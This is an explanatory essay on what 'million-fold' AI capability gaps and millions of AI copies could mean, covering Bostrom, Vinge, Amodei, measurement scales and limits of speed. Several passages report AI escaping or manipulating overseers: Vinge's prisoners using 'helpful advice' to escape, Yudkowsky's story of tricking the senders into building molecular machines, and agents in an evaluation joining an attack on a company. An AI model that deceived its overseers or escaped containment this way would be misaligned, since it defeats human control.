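# Million-Fold Capability Gaps and Millions of AI Copies: How to Reason About Them

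## What do people mean by a million-fold gap and a million copies?

Writers on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) use the number one million in two ways. Some describe a single system whose abilities exceed any person's by a factor of about a million. Others describe a million or more AI systems working at the same time, each roughly as good as a human expert. The first idea goes back at least to the early 1990s. The best-known recent version of the second comes from a 2024 essay by the head of an AI company.

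The two claims need different evidence. Someone who doubts that anything could think a million times better than Einstein may still accept that a data centre could run a million copies of a competent artificial chemist, since that requires only one such chemist and enough hardware. How much chemistry the copies would get done would still depend on how well the work could be divided among them.

Popular accounts often conflate the two claims. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, notes that electronic signals travel millions of times faster than those in a brain and that software is easy to copy, and describes the result as a "hive of thousands or millions of supergeniuses" with perfect coordination. This description assumes that each member far exceeds a human, that there are very many of them, and that they can work together with no overhead. Any one of these assumptions could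 be true while the others are false.

### The vocabulary

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a million is six orders of magnitude.

A model is a computer program that acquired its abilities by training on data. The models discussed here are mostly large language models, which take in text (and often images or sound) and produce text. Training produces a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can start the model as many times as the hardware allows. Each running process is called a copy, or instance. Copies with the same weights start with the same knowledge and skills, and differ only in what they have read and done since.

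Language models read and write in tokens, short pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Training compute is the computation developers use to set a model's weights, and inference compute is the computation they use afterwards, each time a copy of the model reads or writes. Training a large model takes an enormous cluster of chips, and the same chips can run copies once training ends, so developers could go quickly from one finished model to a great many copies. AISafety.info contrasts this with the science fiction story in which a genius inventor designs a robot and has only that one.

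A copy becomes an agent when it uses tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, over many steps to pursue a goal. A swarm is a large group of agents that work at the same time and can exchange messages or results.

Expert-level AI does the cognitive work of a field about as well as a strong human professional in it. Superintelligence greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. The gap between the two is large. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses "smarter-than-human AI" for a system that is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals, though the margin may be small and the system may still be worse at a few tasks. It reserves "superintelligence" for a system that no individual or group of humans could compete with in any domain of practical importance.

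### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguished three ways a system could exceed humans: by thinking faster, by being more numerous and well organised, and by thinking better.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a software replica of a human brain, on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed it would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed it would get through a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day, and this checks out: a thousand years contain about 8.8 million hours, and a millionth of that is just under nine hours. (His teacup, which a mind at 10,000 times human speed watches fall for "several hours", is a little generous. A cup that falls one metre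 lands after about 0.45 seconds, which such a mind would experience as an hour and a quarter.)

Long-distance messages would seem slow to a mind running a million times faster than ours. Light travels roughly a million times faster than a jet plane, so a message to the other side of the world would seem to take as long as the flight seems to take us. Bostrom suggests that very fast minds on the same team might want to run in the same building.

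A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current system. To illustrate the idea, Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our communication and coordination technology but a million times our population. If at least one in every ten billion people is a scientist of Newton's or Einstein's calibre, MegaEarth's seven quadrillion inhabitants would include at least 700,000 such scientists living at the same time. Bostrom deliberately sets a high bar for collective superintelligence, and says a 50% increase in the world's population would fall far short of it. Collectives do best on problems that split into parts people can solve in parallel and check separately, such as building a space shuttle.

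The figure of 700,000 depends on genius appearing in proportion to population. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace's online reading-group guide to the chapter, objected that there may now be 1,000 or 10,000 times as many composers as in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, with better training, but there are not a thousand Mozarts. Others replied that earlier generations had already made the easy discoveries, leaving harder problems for equally gifted successors. One participant knew of no readily available evidence that could distinguish between these explanations.

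A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Nobody has experience of one, so Bostrom reasons from animals. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power than people do, and ants live in large, well-ordered societies, but none of them has complex language or much capacity for abstract reasoning. Much of the difference comes from the architecture of the human brain. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

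Having many more minds may be a poor substitute for that kind of advantage. Bostrom notes that Proust wrote *In Search of Lost Time* alone, and asks whether an office building full of mediocre writers could produce its equal. He expects the same difficulty with problems whose parts all depend on one another and whose steps can't be verified separately. Some scientific breakthroughs may depend on solving such problems.

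Grace draws a comparison with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. To separate speed from numbers, she gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching in parallel finish only a little sooner than one would. From this she infers that a fast mind can do anything a comparable collective can, at least as well. She considers a group's diversity of knowledge and approaches as an exception, but adds that one fast system could take varied approaches in turn. She finds it much less obvious how to multiply the quality of intelligence by a given factor. "A million times" therefore has a plain meaning for speed (a ratio of clock times) and for numbers (a head count), but no agreed meaning for quality.

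Bostrom also holds that any of the three forms could in time develop the technology to create the others. Wilks (2019), in a lecture at Gresham College in London, called this an odd conclusion to draw about an intelligence that is merely much faster. The disagreement matters for the million copies because, if Bostrom is right, a large population of expert-level copies could lead to a mind better than any expert, whereas otherwise it might remain a large population of experts.

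Whether such a population already counts as a "superintelligence" depends on the definition. In an earlier essay, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom required "an intellect" much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they perform much worse than a single brain at many things, such as holding a real-time conversation. In his 2014 book, he includes loosely organised collectives if they perform well enough.

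### Where the claims come from

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good described a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", but he didn't put a number on the gap. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

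In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge used a million-fold gap in thinking speed in an argument about confinement. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. He also quoted Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. Vinge himself expected it later, and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

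Vinge called a mind of this sort, human in kind but very fast, "weak superhumanity". He reserved "strong superhumanity" for minds that were more than just faster, and doubted that a dog's mind would ever reach a human insight, even run at very high speed. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence was only about the weak kind. In an early pairing of the two big numbers, he also described the growing internet as a data processor like the biosphere, but a million times faster and with "millions of humanly intelligent agents" (its human users).

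Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), calculated that a human mind running a million times faster, with no other change, would live through a subjective year in about 31 seconds of outside time, because a year has about 31.5 million seconds. The speed-up alone would not give this mind any new kind of insight.

The figure of a million has some basis in hardware. Bostrom puts the peak firing rate of neurons at about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at two billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while light travels at 300 million metres a second, at least two and a half million times as fast. These ratios compare components, which are a loose guide to the speed of thought, because a brain runs billions of slow neurons at once and an AI model may need a great many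 fast operations to produce a single word. AISafety.info also notes that doing the same computation in a millionth of the time takes a million times as much computing power. In the ideal case, the same hardware could instead run a million copies at ordinary speed.

Behind the interest in either number lies the premise that thinking is scarce. Bostrom (2009), in a short essay that also bears the title *Superintelligence*, called human brain power arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of human civilization". Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), asked what would happen if that limit were lifted by numbers as well as by skill. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. He summed up his picture as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and defined what he calls "powerful AI" by these properties:

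- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing.
- It has every interface available to a person who works remotely, from text and video to mouse, keyboard and internet access.
- It can take a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and carry it out on its own, asking for clarification as a good employee would.
- It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
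- The resources that trained it can run millions of copies, each of which absorbs information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular work.

Amodei stipulates these properties to ask what would follow from them. He thought such AI could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. He assumes more than "a million experts", because each copy is better than the best people in most fields. But the speedup he assumes is four to five orders of magnitude smaller than Vinge's or Yudkowsky's. One million copies at 10 to 100 times human speed would match the thinking time of 10 to 100 million people. Amodei repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), and Fortune (2026) reported that he now likened powerful AI to a country of 50 million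 Nobel laureates. He does not expect such a country to transform the world in days, because factors such as slow experiments, missing data and legal constraints would hold it back.

By early October 2026, parts of this description fit real systems. OpenAI announced in September that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), the company published 722 manuscripts by the same model, many with computer-checkable proofs, and cautioned that the others could contain errors. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those agents were a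 swarm in the full sense, but a group roughly a thousand times smaller than a million. Amodei's central premise is still hypothetical. No company has publicly demonstrated a model that outdoes the best people across most fields on projects that last weeks, let alone millions of copies of one. A mind that thinks a million times faster than a person also remains a thought experiment.

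## What can be a million times greater, and what cannot?

"A million times greater" is meaningful only on some kinds of scale. It makes sense for seconds, dollars and head counts, but not for IQ points. Most measures of AI capability fall somewhere in between, because a factor of a million on one of them may be a modest step on another.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales by how their numbers can be changed without becoming wrong. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) uses length as an example. Inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so whether a claim about lengths is true should not depend on which unit is used.

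An ordinal scale gives only an order. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals by which scratches which, with diamond at 10 and corundum at 9. Renumbering diamond as 50 would leave the order unchanged, so the scale doesn't measure how much harder diamond is than corundum.

On an interval scale, the steps are equal but the zero is set by convention. The rise from 10°C to 20°C equals the rise from 20°C to 30°C, and this stays true in Fahrenheit. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50, and their ratio is 1.36 instead of 2.

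"A million times greater" is a claim about a ratio, so it needs a ratio scale. On a ratio scale, zero means none of the quantity. *Introductory Statistics*, a textbook, calls this a rational zero. Only the unit can be chosen, and changing it doesn't affect ratios, so a plank that is twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres. Without a rational zero, it makes no sense to claim that a person who scores 30 on a test has twice as much of the measured attribute as a person who scores 15.

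Velleman and Wilkinson's *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* objects to using this classification to guide the design of statistical software, and argues that it ignores decades of work on data analysis. Those objections don't affect the narrower point needed here, that a ratio isn't a fact about the thing itself if it changes when somebody moves the scale's zero point.

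IQ fails this test. Test makers set the average score at 100 and one standard deviation at 15 points, so an IQ mostly shows where a person ranks among other people. (Stevens's later table, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists standard scores of this kind under interval scales, with a question mark.) Under the usual bell curve, about one person in a million scores 171 or more, and the top scorer among eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195. A million times the average would be an IQ of 100 million, or 6.7 million standard deviations above the mean, and no population could be large enough for that score to mean anything.

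### What a factor of a million comes to

Prices can differ by a factor of a million, and a ratio that large can matter a great deal even when skill stays the same. Work that costs $100 an hour would cost a hundredth of a cent an hour at a millionth of the price. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, told 80,000 Hours that human-level AI at 10 cents an hour would have massive implications, because companies would try to shift all kinds of jobs onto it. At $10,000 an hour, which is 100,000 times as much, the same system might change very little at first.

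Chess federations rate players on the Elo scale, which turns the difference between two ratings into expected results. If the difference is *d*, the odds in favour of the stronger player are 10^(*d*/400) to 1, counting a draw as half a win. Every 400 points of lead multiplies the odds by ten, so million-to-one odds take a lead of 2,400 points.

Human chess already spans about a million-fold range in the odds of winning. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was 2882, and a player 2,400 points below him would be a beginner. Nobody has played the millions of games it would take to check those odds directly, so the figure comes from chaining together results between players of more similar strength. Only the odds differ by a factor of a million. Ratings have no natural zero, and adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would change no prediction, so dividing Carlsen's 2882 by the beginner's 482 doesn't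 show that he is six times as good.

METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A million times that is about 58,000 hours, or 29 years of work at 2,000 hours a year. A model with that horizon would have an even chance of finishing a software project that would take one engineer most of a career. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself would take.

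This conversion is shaky, though. Minutes form a ratio scale, but equal multiples of minutes need not be equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, and estimated that difficulty for AI hardly rises with task length between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They also see no prior reason why longer tasks should follow the pattern of the existing ones, which run to about 30 hours. Twenty-nine working years is nearly 2,000 times longer than that.

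**Training compute.** Language models learn by predicting the next token, and test loss measures how badly they predict text they haven't seen. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord uses graphs that OpenAI researchers published in 2020. On these graphs, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so to halve the loss, developers must multiply compute by 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or just over a million. Ord says developers have already achieved one such halving. A second would take another factor of a million, and he thinks a third is probably out of reach.

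Ord argues that halving the loss for a million times the compute is a terrible return on resources. But loss is a logarithmic measure. At a loss of 6, a model's uncertainty about the next token is equivalent to a choice among about 400 equally likely tokens (e^6 ≈ 403), and at a loss of 3, among about 20. Ord also notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the compute of the model before, and that each brought a very perceptible leap. A million is a bit more than three factors of 70, so the increase that halves the loss would also bring about three leaps of that size, if the pattern holds. He accepts that real-world effects may scale much better than the technical measures do.

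### Why a capability index supports differences but not ratios

Any single benchmark soon becomes too easy, so the research organisation Epoch AI combines many of them into one Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The predicted score is

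σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

The formula uses capability and difficulty only through their difference, *C* − *D*. Predictions stay the same if we add one constant to every capability and difficulty, or if we divide them all by a number and multiply the slopes by that same number. The zero and the unit are therefore conventions, as they are in Celsius. Ho and colleagues put zero at the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that Epoch's published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

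Stretching and shifting a capability scale changes the ratios between its scores. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4 scores 1.60, so GPT-5 looks 1.66 times as capable. If we stretch and shift that scale so that the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet goes from 1.81 to 130 and GPT-5 goes to 150, GPT-4 goes to 125 and the ratio falls to 1.2, although the models haven't changed. Comparisons between differences stay the same, so OpenAI's o1-mini is 53% of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on both scales.

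A difference on the index can still correspond to a ratio of something else. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predict METR's horizons fairly well, with the horizon in minutes equal to exp(3.69*C* − 4.58). By this formula, a million-fold longer horizon requires an increase of ln(1,000,000)/3.69, or about 3.7 units, which is roughly three and a half times the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. They measured frontier progress at 0.55 units a year, and at that rate the increase would take a little under seven years. This extrapolation is subject to all the doubts about very long tasks, but it illustrates how a million-fold ratio can correspond to a fairly ordinary difference on a logarithmic scale.

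At least one paper attempts a true ratio scale. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) gives models sequences to continue and measures the difficulty of each sequence in bits. Roughly, the difficulty is the lowest possible sum of two quantities: the information in a hint that lets a small reference model find the continuation, and the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens the model uses. A model's ability is the difficulty at which it solves half the sequences. Each extra bit doubles the work for a systematic search through possible answers, so a million times more search adds only about 20 bits.

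OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved about two thirds of sequences at 129 bits and one third at 190, which puts its ability near 160. Twenty more bits would be a noticeable but modest improvement. A million times its ability, read literally, would be 160 million bits, and the hardest sequence in the test has 380. So the phrase remains ambiguous even here. The scale also has some way to go before anyone should lean on its ratios: the result rests on 51 sequences, covers no other kind of problem, and shifts with the reference model. (With a different one, Sol's ability comes out near 152.)

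### Does a large gap need a single scale?

Some critics deny that these scales measure any single quantity. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, complains that people picture intelligence as a sound level in decibels, which can be turned up far past the human level. He challenges anyone to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. There is no accepted order, and a squirrel that remembers where it hid several thousand acorns outdoes any human at that task. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

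The animals do count against a single ranking, but that conclusion goes too far. If a system beat people at every cognitive task, it would come out ahead however one weighted the tasks, so we wouldn't need a single scale to rank it above them. Kelly answers that engineering always involves trade-offs, so no single entity will do everything better than we do. This is a forecast, and it has held up less well than the argument about animals. In 2017 he could point to calculators and search engines, each superhuman at a few things. The economist Noah Smith now observes on his blog, Noahpinion, that people's remaining mental advantages tend to vanish almost as quickly as anyone identifies them.

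Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make this case more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. There are many possible goals and environments and no correct way to list or weight them, so one model of general intelligence might give a system a score of 3.56 while another, about equally plausible, would give it a very different score. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and subhuman at others in combinations that no human shows.

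A made-up example shows how much the weighting matters. Suppose a system is a million times as good as a person at arithmetic, measured in sums per second, and a tenth as good at making sense of a cluttered room. The ordinary average of the two ratios is about 500,000, while the geometric mean, the usual choice for averaging ratios, is about 316. Someone who cares most about the weakest skill will report 0.1.

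I think this argument rules out any exact figure for overall intelligence, but it is much weaker against rough indices. Among current models, abilities mostly rise together, though in principle they could vary independently. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single number that Ho and colleagues assign to each model accounts for about 81% of the variation. The exceptions look like specialisation. Claude models, for example, do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. But this correlation holds among language models built in similar ways and tested on similar tasks, so it doesn't provide a scale for comparing a model with a person, and still less with an animal.

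Chilson and Schwitzgebel also point out that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless there is a scale for measuring it. Recent data support this point. METR's time horizons have grown exponentially, while the capability scores of Ho and colleagues have risen in roughly a straight line, even though the two measures cover many of the same models. Whether AI progress is exponential therefore depends on the measure used.

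François Chollet, who designs tests of AI capability, thinks intelligence has an upper bound. In posts from March 2026 that Noahpinion quotes, he mocks the idea of a future AI with an IQ of 10,000. He writes that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and compares improving it to making a ball rounder rather than making a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly round, further work makes little difference. He grants that smart humans aren't quite at the bound and that machines will have more speed and memory, but says people can get most of those advantages from external tools.

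If intelligence is a ratio of this kind, only a system that starts at or below a millionth of the maximum can improve a million-fold. An engine that turns 40% of its fuel's energy into motion can never become more than 2.5 times as efficient. But Chollet doesn't measure how close people are to the bound, which determines how far a machine could surpass them. Small gains near a limit can also have large effects. A worker who gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a chain of 1,000 steps without error about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.99% per step, the same worker succeeds nine times in ten. (This assumes errors are independent and can't be corrected, so it exaggerates the difference for most real work.) The bound also doesn't prevent an efficient system from running on more hardware or using more data. Smith similarly replies that even if individual minds are near a ceiling,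 machines could bring huge productivity gains because people can build more of them and they handle far more data than we do.

In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, part of their book's online supplement, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares concede that it is not. But they argue that humans far outclass chimpanzees even though animal intelligence isn't a scalar either, and that a similar qualitative gap could open between AI and us despite whatever bottlenecks and plateaus AI runs into.

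This seems right as a reply to Kelly, whose argument works only if the lack of a scale rules out a large advantage. It is much less useful as evidence about how large the advantage would be. Their example of what human intelligence can do is the Moon landing, which took hundreds of thousands of people and centuries of accumulated science. Nobody can tell from this example how much of our lead over chimpanzees comes from better individual brains and how much from numbers, language and shared knowledge, which is most of what one would want to know for a forecast about a million AI copies.

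### How to read a million-fold claim

A usable claim specifies which quantity is a million times greater, what the task is, and how that quantity translates into results. "A million times smarter than Einstein" doesn't specify a quantity. "A million times the training compute" does, and for the task of predicting text, researchers have measured how loss falls as compute grows, though nobody has a formula that leads from lower loss to, say, new drugs. "A million copies of an expert chemist" specifies both a quantity and a task, and the results depend on how much each additional chemist adds when a great many are already at work.

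## What could a far more capable mind do, and how much can we foresee?

The value of a million-fold speed-up depends on whether an ordinary mind, given enough time, could achieve whatever a brilliant one could.

### Can speed stand in for quality?

Vinge thought that speed alone couldn't produce a new kind of insight, which is why he called a mind that is merely fast "weakly superhuman". He doubted that a thousand years of "doggy living" at high speed would add up to any human insight, although a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it first. Extra speed gives more of whatever a mind already produces, so a dog that would never think about prime numbers at normal speed won't do so at a higher one.

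To apply this to people, Vinge has to assume that some insights are beyond us however fast we think. His evidence is the analogy with animals. He couldn't have given an example of such an insight, because we could understand anything he could explain to us.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, started instead with a mind that nobody thinks inadequate. He imagined software that says whatever Albert Einstein would say, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. (The arithmetic is about right, since the real Einstein took about a year over the first and ten more over the second.)

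The psychologist Steven Pinker replied that a constant-factor speedup helps little when the search space grows exponentially, as the space of possible theories must. He argued that progress depends on searching the tiny part of that space where true theories are likely to be, which takes quality of thought. Aaronson answered that his example already includes that quality, because the simulated Einstein has the real one's talent for finding shortcuts as well as the extra speed.

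Aaronson's answer works for his example. A blind search that runs a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more yes-or-no choices in the same time (2^10 = 1,024), whereas an Einstein who runs a thousand times faster does a thousand years of Einstein's work in a year. But not all of that work would necessarily lead to discoveries. The real Einstein spent much of his last thirty years on a unified field theory that never worked. Vinge also expected a mind that was only faster than a human's to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, though three weeks would give a mind running at a million times human speed more than 57,000 years of thinking.

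Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is a short story about speed and quality combined. Its humans have an average IQ of 140, and one in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker, sending one bit per second. The flickering stops after 4,194,304 bits, which take about a month and a half, and resumes ten years later with a slightly different pattern. The patterns are frames of something like a video from another universe, and within a few frames physicists have a good theory of how that universe works. Much later, humanity persuades the senders to give it internet access and tricks one of them into mixing the ingredients for molecular machines. The time from first contact to the machines is three days for the senders and half a billion years for the humans.

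The humans in the story stand for an AI, and the senders stand for us. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts a limit, because each extra bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities (weighted by probability), but he places that limit far above anything scientists achieve.

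The story doesn't show how much speed alone could achieve, because the humans are both faster and cleverer than the senders. Half a billion years in three days is a speed ratio of about 60 billion. The story also assumes that the frames contain enough information to identify the right physics, and that this physics is simple enough to find.

A computational physicist disputed the claim about the apple in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). Newton's law implies that two apples attract each other, but 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (The post gives a figure more than ten times smaller, apparently because of an arithmetic error, but a webcam couldn't detect either movement.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder than this attraction does. The frames could equally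 have come from a camera on an accelerating spaceship. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball and a delicate balance shielded from draughts. The physicist also invites readers to deduce physics from pictures of an apple and some grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics made without using Newton's or Einstein's theory of gravity.

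Commenters objected that relativity might be mathematically simple enough for a very good mind to conceive without such evidence. Yudkowsky claimed no more than that. But a hypothesis is of little practical use while the data can't distinguish it from its rivals. Better thinking could greatly reduce the data needed for a discovery, but it couldn't recover a fact that left no trace in the data.

### Are humans universal explainers?

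In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, the physicist David Deutsch (2019) denies that anything like strong superhumanity is possible. Any computer with a universal set of basic operations can emulate any other, and he regards thinking as computation. He concludes that human brains can think anything an artificial mind can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity". Technology can equalise both, since people could use the same hardware to speed up their own thought.

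In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch discussed the astronomer Martin Rees's suggestion that, just as apes can't comprehend quantum mechanics, aliens might comprehend something beyond it that we never could. Deutsch replied that if this took a special piece of brain, that piece would itself be just a computer, and an artificial device that sent the same signals could do its job for us. Aaronson had made the related point in *The Singularity Is Far* that past a certain threshold every machine can simulate every other, so we could follow what minds ten thousand times faster than ours were doing, though only in "extreme slow motion".

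Deutsch also told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone changed it neuron by neuron. Apes then have nearly suitable hardware and still do no physics, so the program must make most of the difference. Whether the human program can reach every explanation is a separate question from what the hardware can run, and the theory of computation doesn't settle it. Deutsch argues that it can, based on Karl Popper's view that all new knowledge comes from conjecture and criticism, which would mean that every thinking being creates knowledge in fundamentally the same way. Even if Popper was right, one mind could still make far better conjectures than another.

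The exception for speed and memory is also very large. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, includes the objection that a truly universal machine has infinite memory and accepts any program, and that people meet neither condition. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on the limits of computation, compares us to an ant. With galaxies of notebooks and billions of years, an ant could perhaps work out human civilisation, but the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant. A person doing one step of arithmetic per second would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of work by a machine that does 10^15 steps per second.

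Patel pressed Deutsch on differences between people. More than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people can't total a bank deposit slip. Deutsch said that for a group this large the cause must be software, by which he meant culture, interests and acquired ideas, and that with different software these people could learn quantum computing. Patel found this hard to reconcile with the similar IQ scores of identical twins raised apart. Deutsch thought an unmeasured trait might explain the similarity.

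Universality can still be true despite this objection, because it concerns what minds could do with enough time and the right education. A forecast of what they will do by some date also has to account for speed. A machine that is a million times faster would keep its lead until somebody built technology to speed up human thought, and none exists.

### From chimpanzee to human to machine

People who expect a large gap in quality, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, usually point to the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains and share the same general plan, and the two lineages separated only about six or seven million years ago. On this account, a modest biological change made an enormous difference to what the animal could do.

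Evolution probably didn't produce the best possible mind. Aaronson, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, writes that our brains were constrained by the width of the birth canal, the need to move about and a tight supply of energy. They were also under no selection pressure to be good at algebraic number theory. *Plenty of Room Above Us* adds the slow firing of neurons, and calls the human level an accidental marker rather than a natural plateau. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while a data centre can draw hundreds of megawatts. If the gap between an average person and a genius is small compared with the gap between a chimpanzee and a person, machines could pass through the whole human range and keep improving.

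This is good evidence that minds more capable than ours are possible. But we can infer little from it about how much more they could achieve, because knowing that a mind could be larger or use more energy doesn't show what it would do with either.

Shared knowledge also accounts for part of our lead over chimpanzees, and judging by prehistory, it is probably a large part. People had brains much like ours for hundreds of thousands of years, and for nearly all of that time their technology barely changed. Deutsch infers that the human brain evolved because it was good at preserving know-how, not because it enabled innovation, since in a typical generation nobody benefited from any innovation. A modern engineer is far ahead of a prehistoric one with a similar brain, mostly because of accumulated knowledge. An AI would share that knowledge with us, so a better brain alone might give it a much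 smaller lead over us than we have over chimpanzees.

Culture can't be the whole explanation, though. Chimpanzees have had just as long to accumulate it and have accumulated very little, so something about individual humans made accumulation possible. Deutsch thinks it was the ability to work out what another person is trying to do, which lets humans copy complicated behaviour. He says no other living ape can do this.

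The disagreement is therefore about whether our ancestors crossed a threshold or improved gradually. If they crossed a threshold, there may be no comparable step left for a machine to take, but if they improved gradually, further improvement should keep bringing new abilities. Evolution has produced only one species that builds spacecraft, and that single case is consistent with both views.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

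Vinge wrote that science fiction writers had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations soon led to things they could not know. But we can sometimes foresee an outcome without foreseeing the steps that lead to it.

Chess is the standard example of how we can predict a result without predicting the actions that lead to it. If you could predict every move Magnus Carlsen would make, you could play those moves yourself and be as good as he is, so a weaker player must fail to predict some of them. Yet by the Elo formula, which uses only past results, Carlsen's expected score against someone rated 800 points below him is about 99%. We can predict this because we know he chooses his moves in order to win, and thousands of games show how well he does it.

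We can predict that the stronger player will win only if we know its goal. Deutsch points out that a general intelligence could choose not to win, or could abandon a winning line halfway through because another looked more interesting. Its strength would then tell us little about the result. In his exchange with Aaronson, Pinker similarly argued that whether a basketball strategy is intelligent depends on whether the team is trying to win or lose, and can depend on whether it is playing under professional or college rules. He concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. Even if we don't go that far, we can accept that "the stronger player will win" is meaningless unless we specify the game.

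Some games also leave no room for greater skill. Two careful players always draw at noughts and crosses, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a careful child. Outside games, people often don't know all the possible moves, so it is hard to predict whether a stronger opponent will succeed. It may find a move nobody had thought of, or it may face an obstacle that no move can remove.

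### Three cases where a million buys little

For some tasks we can calculate how much a million-fold advantage would help. A million is about twenty doublings, so if each additional step doubles the difficulty of a task, the advantage allows only about twenty more steps.

Weather is a good example. If errors in a forecast double every two days, an initial error *e* grows to *e* × 2^(*t*/2) after *t* days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some fixed size. Initial measurements a million times more accurate would postpone that point by 2 × log₂(1,000,000), or about 40 days, turning a ten-day forecast into a fifty-day one. A one-year forecast would require measurements more than 10^53 times as accurate as those for a ten-day forecast. Real forecasts would gain even less, because errors on the scale of a single thundercloud grow much faster than this.

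Brute-force search has a similar limit. With *n* variables that can each be 0 or 1, there are 2^*n* combinations, so each extra variable doubles the work. A computer that tests a billion combinations per second can test every combination of 46 variables in a day, and one a million times faster can do the same for 66.

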